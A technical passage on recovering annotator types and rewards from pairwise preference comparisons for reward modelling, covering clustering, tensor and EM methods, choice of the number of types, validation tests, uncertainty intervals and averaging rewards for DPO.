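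The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features, q is the number of shared dimensions, and ε is the target error.

| Method | Answers per person | What it recovers | Main assumptions | Total comparisons that suffice | Computing cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-win spectral clustering | Dozens | Groups of people, then item scores | Shared items, random pairs, equally large types | K² max{n, m}, or K²n for scores alone | Low | Loses small types, misplaces people with few answers |
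| Tensor decomposition | 3 or more | Scores and weights | Shared pool of pairs, linearly independent types | ℓK^3.5 n³ | Low | Noise swamps the third moments |
| Slates of different sizes | 1 | Strengths of two types | Exact multinomial logit, known weights | n⁴/ε² choices | Very low | Small errors in the shares grow |
| EM on item scores | A few comparisons or a ranking | Scores, weights, responsibilities | Shared items, a good start | No full guarantee; about Kn² choices for a spectral start from full rankings | Minutes to hours | Merges two types and fits another twice |
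| Tensor method on features | 1 | Directions of the types' weight vectors | Known feature density | d³K⁴/ε² | Low once the density is known | Real text features break the density assumption |
| Shared map, personal weights | Several times q | Each person's reward; types only after clustering | Few shared dimensions | q(d + m)/ε² | One network | Too few answers per person |
| EM on K reward models | Several | K reward models or policies | Features that capture the disagreement, a good start | None proved | K models, several rounds | Majority members fill a rare type's group |
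| Variational preference learning | Several | A vector for each person | An encoder that can read preferences from answers | None proved | One reward model and an encoder | The vector collapses or ignores preferences |

These bounds do not show which method will work better on a given data set. For two types, 40 items and 200 people, with every constant set to 1 and the logarithmic factors included, the bound for clustering is about 83,000 comparisons. The bound for the tensor method, with three answers per person, is about 400 million. Most of that difference comes from the slack in the tensor proof described earlier. Using the tighter count of n²(log n)³, and leaving the factors for K out of both bounds, reduces the ratio from nearly 5,000 to about 12. The guarantees also differ, since the tensor theorem bounds the error for every type, while the clustering theorem gives a relative error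 of order 1/log m for most people.

### 200 people who each judge 50 pairs

Suppose 200 people each judge 50 random pairs from 40 shared items. There are 780 possible pairs, so about 13 people judge each pair, and any two people share about three pairs.

The tensor method is a poor choice here because, on average, fewer than one person has judged both of any two given pairs, and only about 0.05 people have judged all of any three. Net-win clustering suits the data much better, even though the data don't meet its condition. For two equally large types, the data fall short of the condition in the theorem on score errors by a factor of four, and the clustering theorem's constant of 512 raises that factor to about 2,000.

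A direct calculation is more encouraging. If the types' scores are unrelated and spread over a range of 5, the normal approximation used earlier for ten answers implies that 50 answers per person would misplace about 0.1% of people. This assumes the true scores are known. Each type of 100 people supplies 5,000 comparisons, enough to estimate a score with a standard error of about 0.17. A type with ten members supplies 500, which raises the standard error to about 0.5.

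Real types probably agree on most items. If they differ on only five of the 40, about one person in eight is put in the wrong group even when the scores are known. It therefore makes sense to start soft EM from the spectral groups, formed with k-means. These groups are best formed from all the answers, because sample splitting helps the proof but wastes half of a small data set.

### 20,000 people who each judge three unique pairs

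Now suppose 20,000 people each judge three pairs that nobody else sees. This gives six times as many comparisons, but without shared items, only the methods that use features can work.

With 4,096 features, two types have 8,192 weights, which leaves about seven comparisons per weight. Using 20 well-chosen features raises that to 1,500, and soft EM with two or three linear reward functions is then reasonable if the developer wants each type's reward function and share of the population, but not each person's type. Assigning people to types from three answers each misplaces 35% of them when the types choose with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Variational preference learning needs more answers per person for the same reason.

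A quick check can show whether there is anything to find. Fit a single reward model, and let e be an answer (1 or 0) minus its predicted probability. For two answers by the same person and one feature difference δ, average the product

e₁ e₂ δ₁ δ₂

over everyone. If all annotators share one reward function that the model fits well, this average is close to zero. If they differ in how they weight the feature, it is positive. Each person supplies three pairs of answers, so there are 60,000 products. With δ scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and predictions near 0.5, the average reaches two standard errors when two equally common types have weights 0.18 above and below the mean. Such types would choose with probabilities of only about 0.545 and 0.455 when δ is 1.

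A small change in the design, having each person judge three pairs from a shared pool of ten, would help more than any algorithm. About 1,300 people would then have judged any given two pairs, and 167 any given three.

### Choosing the number of types

The most useful guide for choosing K, the number of types, is the likelihood the model assigns to held-out answers from people in the training data. The developer hides some of each person's answers, fits the model to the rest, and computes responsibilities from the visible answers only. The score for a hidden answer is log Σ_k q_uk P_k(answer), where q_uk is the responsibility of type k for person u.

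Holding out all of a person's answers is a much less informative test. With the 0.9/0.1 types, even the correct two-type model predicts a new person's first answer no better than a single model does. If the two-type model is given one earlier answer from that person, its log loss on the next answer falls from 0.69 to 0.47.

The gain is much smaller for weakly separated types. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and two visible answers, the gain is 0.0015 per hidden answer. With 20,000 people and one hidden answer each, this gain is about four standard errors if we know the types exactly. Errors in a fitted reward model could easily hide it.

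The Bayesian information criterion, which Nguyen and Zhang use, needs no held-out data. It subtracts (p/2) log N from the log-likelihood, where p is the number of parameters and N the sample size. Mixtures cause three problems for it:

- N could mean people or comparisons. In the 200-person example, one more type adds 39 scores and a weight, so the penalty is 106 if N counts people and 184 if it counts comparisons.
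- The usual derivation assumes that the data determine every parameter. If the extra type does not exist, its weight can be zero and its scores can be anything.
- The penalty is hard on small types. Ten people who give 500 answers must each gain at least 0.21 in log-likelihood per answer to cover a penalty of 106. A type with unrelated scores gains about 0.65, but one that differs from the majority on a fifth of pairs gains only about 0.13, so the criterion would reject a real type.

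Counting parameters makes even less sense for neural reward models, whose effective flexibility depends on how long and how hard the developer trains them.

A useful additional check is to fit the model to two random halves of the people and see whether the same types appear in both. If they don't, the types may be unreliable. Types that appear in both halves can still be wrong, because the model may merge the same two types each time.

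We can detect too few types from the residuals, which are the answers minus the fitted type's predicted probabilities. Within each type, the residuals for two answers by the same person should be uncorrelated. If they are correlated, the type probably contains several groups. When there are too many types, two of them often make almost the same predictions, and their separate weights change from run to run while their sum stays steady. Merging them should then leave the held-out likelihood almost unchanged.

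### Testing the result

A developer can run the following tests in order, so that the cheap ones expose a hopeless design before the costly ones begin.

1. Plant synthetic types at the real sample size. Keep the record of who judged which pair, but replace the answers with simulated ones from known types. Run the whole procedure, including the choice of K, and measure the error under the best matching. Reduce the distance between the types and their weights until recovery fails, which gives the detection limit for this data set. Also simulate a population with one reward function, to see how often the procedure invents a second type.
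2. Compare several starts. Match the types between runs before comparing anything. For neural models, compare predictions on a common set of response pairs, because different parameters can give the same rewards. If runs reach different likelihoods, some are stuck at local optima. If they reach the same likelihood with different types, the data do not settle which types are right. When comparing memberships, allow for chance: two random splits of 200 people into halves already agree on about 53% of them after matching.
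3. Refit on resampled people. Draw people with replacement and keep all of each person's answers together. The weight of a 30% type among 200 people has a standard error of at least 3.2 percentage points. Resampling the 10,000 comparisons separately would suggest about 0.5 points, because it treats one person's 50 answers as if 50 people had given them.
4. Predict held-out answers by known people, and report the result for each type as well as the average. A 5% type barely affects the average.
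5. Compare the mixture with a single reward model, and then with a model in which people share one reward function and differ only in how reliably they follow it.

If the types pass, the most convincing further test is to collect new comparisons from people in both groups, using pairs on which the two types make opposite predictions. If 50 people from each group judge one such pair, and their true probabilities of choosing the first response are 0.7 and 0.3, the expected difference between the groups is more than four standard errors.

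### When noise passes for a type

In the earlier population, half of the annotators choose the better response with probability 0.9 and the other half answer at random. A two-type model will fit one type with clear preferences and one that scores all responses equally. It will also predict better than a single model, because knowing who is careless reduces the log loss from 0.61 to 0.51. Better prediction than a single model is therefore weak evidence that annotators have different preferences.

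The noise-only model in the last test gives group k the scores s_kθ, where θ is a list of scores shared by all groups and s_k ≥ 0 is the group's reliability. Groups in this model therefore differ only in how reliably they answer. If separate scores fitted to each type predict held-out answers no better than this model, the "types" are probably differences in care or attention.

The restriction on the sign of s_k matters because a noise model that allows negative reliability can misclassify a minority with different preferences as unreliable annotators. A group with reliability −1 is mathematically identical to a type with exactly opposite preferences. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let reliability depend on an annotator's characteristics, such as age and experience with language models, and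 allow it to be negative, which they interpret as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour.

Real differences in preference can look like unreliability even when the estimated reliabilities are positive. Suppose a group is as consistent as the majority but wants the opposite on a quarter of the questions. If the majority chooses its preferred response with probability 0.9, the group chooses that response 70% of the time on average. A model with one reward function would give the group a reliability of about 0.39, compared with 1 for the majority. When Liu, Lu and Sun fitted their model to PRISM, people unsure whether they had used language models directly got a lower reliability than the baseline group, and people aged 55–64 got a higher one. The data can't show how much of these differences comes from care in answering and how much from agreement with the fitted reward.

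Fang and colleagues describe strong stochastic transitivity, which can be tested without fitting a mixture. It requires that if a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time, then a beats c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c. Any Bradley–Terry model has this property. So does a population that shares one list of scores and varies only in reliability, because every choice probability is then the same increasing function of the score gap. A clear violation, such as a cycle, therefore rules out both explanations if pairs are assigned to people at random. Passing the test proves little, because two equally common types with opposite preferences also pass, with 50% on every pair. In the 200-person example, the share for one pair has a standard error of about 14 points, so the test has to combine many triples.

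Some careless behaviour is consistent enough to resemble a preference. A person who always picks the response on the left looks random if the order is random, but looks like a type if one model's answers always appear on the left. Adding a position term to the preference model, or repeating pairs in reverse order, can reveal this habit. Someone who picks the longer response to avoid reading both is harder to classify, because a person who values detail would make the same choices. The comparisons alone cannot distinguish the two, though response times or written reasons may help.

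### How uncertain the rewards are

For a reward that is linear in features φ, Liu, Lu and Sun prove that the estimated weights are approximately normal in large samples. This gives the 95% interval

r̂(x, y) ± 1.96 √(φᵀSφ/N),

where N is the number of comparisons and S is an estimated covariance matrix that allows for having to learn reliability as well. They fit the reward and reliability in alternation, and the theorem requires a start close enough to the truth. In simulations from their own model with 200 to 600 comparisons, the intervals for four rewards contained the true value 92% to 95% of the time.

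The real-data intervals need more caution. The theory assumes that the 42,306 PRISM comparisons are independent, but they come from about 1,500 people. The interval for the 55–64 age group's coefficient, 0.277 to 0.289, is probably far too narrow, because each person's age is the same across all their answers. Resampling people would be safer.

The paper also makes a mistake when comparing two responses. It adds the variances of their estimated rewards because the responses come from different language models. But the uncertainty comes from the estimated weights, which both rewards share, so the correct variance uses the difference between the two feature vectors. In one example, the estimated rewards are 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for their difference runs from −1.138 to 1.183. If the two estimates have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, the correct interval is about a third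 as wide.

Liu, Lu and Sun also use the intervals to choose among several generated responses, picking the one with the highest lower limit instead of the highest estimate. A separate reward model scored the choices, and the cautious rule did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. For the plain version of the method, the gain was between 0.7% and 2.2%. This caution helps because, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain, training pushes a policy toward responses with high estimated rewards, including those where the estimate is wrong. A reward model can predict held-out answers well and still fail on such responses, so known annotators should compare the trained policy's outputs as a final check.

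None of these intervals accounts for hidden types. With the equally common 0.9/0.1 types, 10,000 comparisons would give an interval of 0 ± 0.04 for the score gap, which is 2.2 for one type and −2.2 for the other. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a 2025 paper that Liu, Lu and Sun cite, allows preferences to differ but covers only a fixed list of items. Liu, Shi and Sun describe valid inference with varied annotators and adaptively chosen questions as a largely open problem.

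For a mixture, a practical substitute is to refit on resampled people, match the types each time and record how much each type's reward gap varies. An individual's reward is also uncertain because the person's type is. If g_k is type k's gap, s_k its standard error, q_k the person's responsibility and ḡ = Σ_k q_k g_k, the variance is

Σ_k q_k s_k² + Σ_k q_k (g_k − ḡ)².

Suppose that after one answer, a person's responsibilities are 0.9 for the type with a gap of 2.2 and 0.1 for the type with a gap of −2.2. Even if both gaps have standard errors of only 0.1, the standard deviation of the person's gap is 1.3. More answers from this person will reduce it substantially, but more annotators will have little effect.

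### When the average reward is enough

A developer who wants one policy for everyone that maximises the average reward may not need to recover the types. Shirali and colleagues study how much annotator information that goal requires.

Anonymous answers are not enough to identify the response with the higher average reward. The proof multiplies everyone's rewards by a factor and adds enough indifferent people to keep the average the same. If everyone prefers response a by a gap of 1, it wins 73% of comparisons. If 10% of people have a gap of 10 and the rest are indifferent, the average gap is still 1, but a wins only 55%. With a gap of 100 for 1% of people, it wins 50.5%. As the factor grows, the data approach those from a wholly indifferent population, regardless of which response has the higher average.

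DPO on anonymous answers ranks responses by how often they beat the alternatives in the data, which can favour a response that nobody likes much. In one example, a third of people strongly want a long summary, a third strongly want a short one, and a third slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, yet the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time.

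Two linked answers per person allow an approximate correction. If Δ is a person's reward gap and Δ̄ its population average, a Taylor expansion gives

P(a beats b) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) Var(Δ).

Linked answers make it possible to estimate the missing variance. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict the probability of two answers by the same person, then use it to estimate how much people's choice probabilities vary for each pair. Dividing that variance by σ′(Δ̄)² gives an estimate of Var(Δ).

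The corrected equation works well when disagreement is mild. If two equally common types choose a with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4, the true average gap is 0.221. An ordinary model estimates 0.201, and the corrected equation gives 0.221. When disagreement is strong, the corrected equation can fail badly. If 70% of people choose a with probability 0.9 and 30% with probability 0.1, the true average gap is 0.88 and an ordinary model estimates 0.66, but the corrected equation's only solution is −2.1, which has the wrong sign.

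If someone from every type labels every pair, an exact method is to keep only the pairs on which all types agree. For K equally common types, the probability that a unanimous choice is a is σ(KΔ̄), where Δ̄ is the average gap. With two types that choose a with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, both pick it 36% of the time and both reject it 6% of the time. The ratio of 6 to 1 gives an average gap of log(6)/2 = 0.90, which is correct. However, the method discards every pair with disagreement, here 58% of the data. Ten types that were all undecided would agree only 0.2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that for more than three types, any consistent loss of this direct kind must ignore all pairs with disagreement. The method also requires the developer to know already who belongs to which type.

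A test of the unanimous-label method used HH-RLHF prompts and three simulated types who wanted long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. The comparison favours the new method because the simulation kept drawing labels for each pair until all three types agreed.

A more practical option is to fit a reward model for each type, average the rewards by weight, relabel the data with the average and then run DPO. This still requires estimating types, but it tolerates some mistakes. Splitting a type into two copies leaves the average unchanged, so overestimating K does little harm. Near-unanimous types remain a problem, because comparisons barely determine how large their reward gaps are. If a type with 10% of the weight chooses one response over another 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, the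 average reward gap between them rises by 0.23, and telling those two rates apart takes hundreds of answers from that type.
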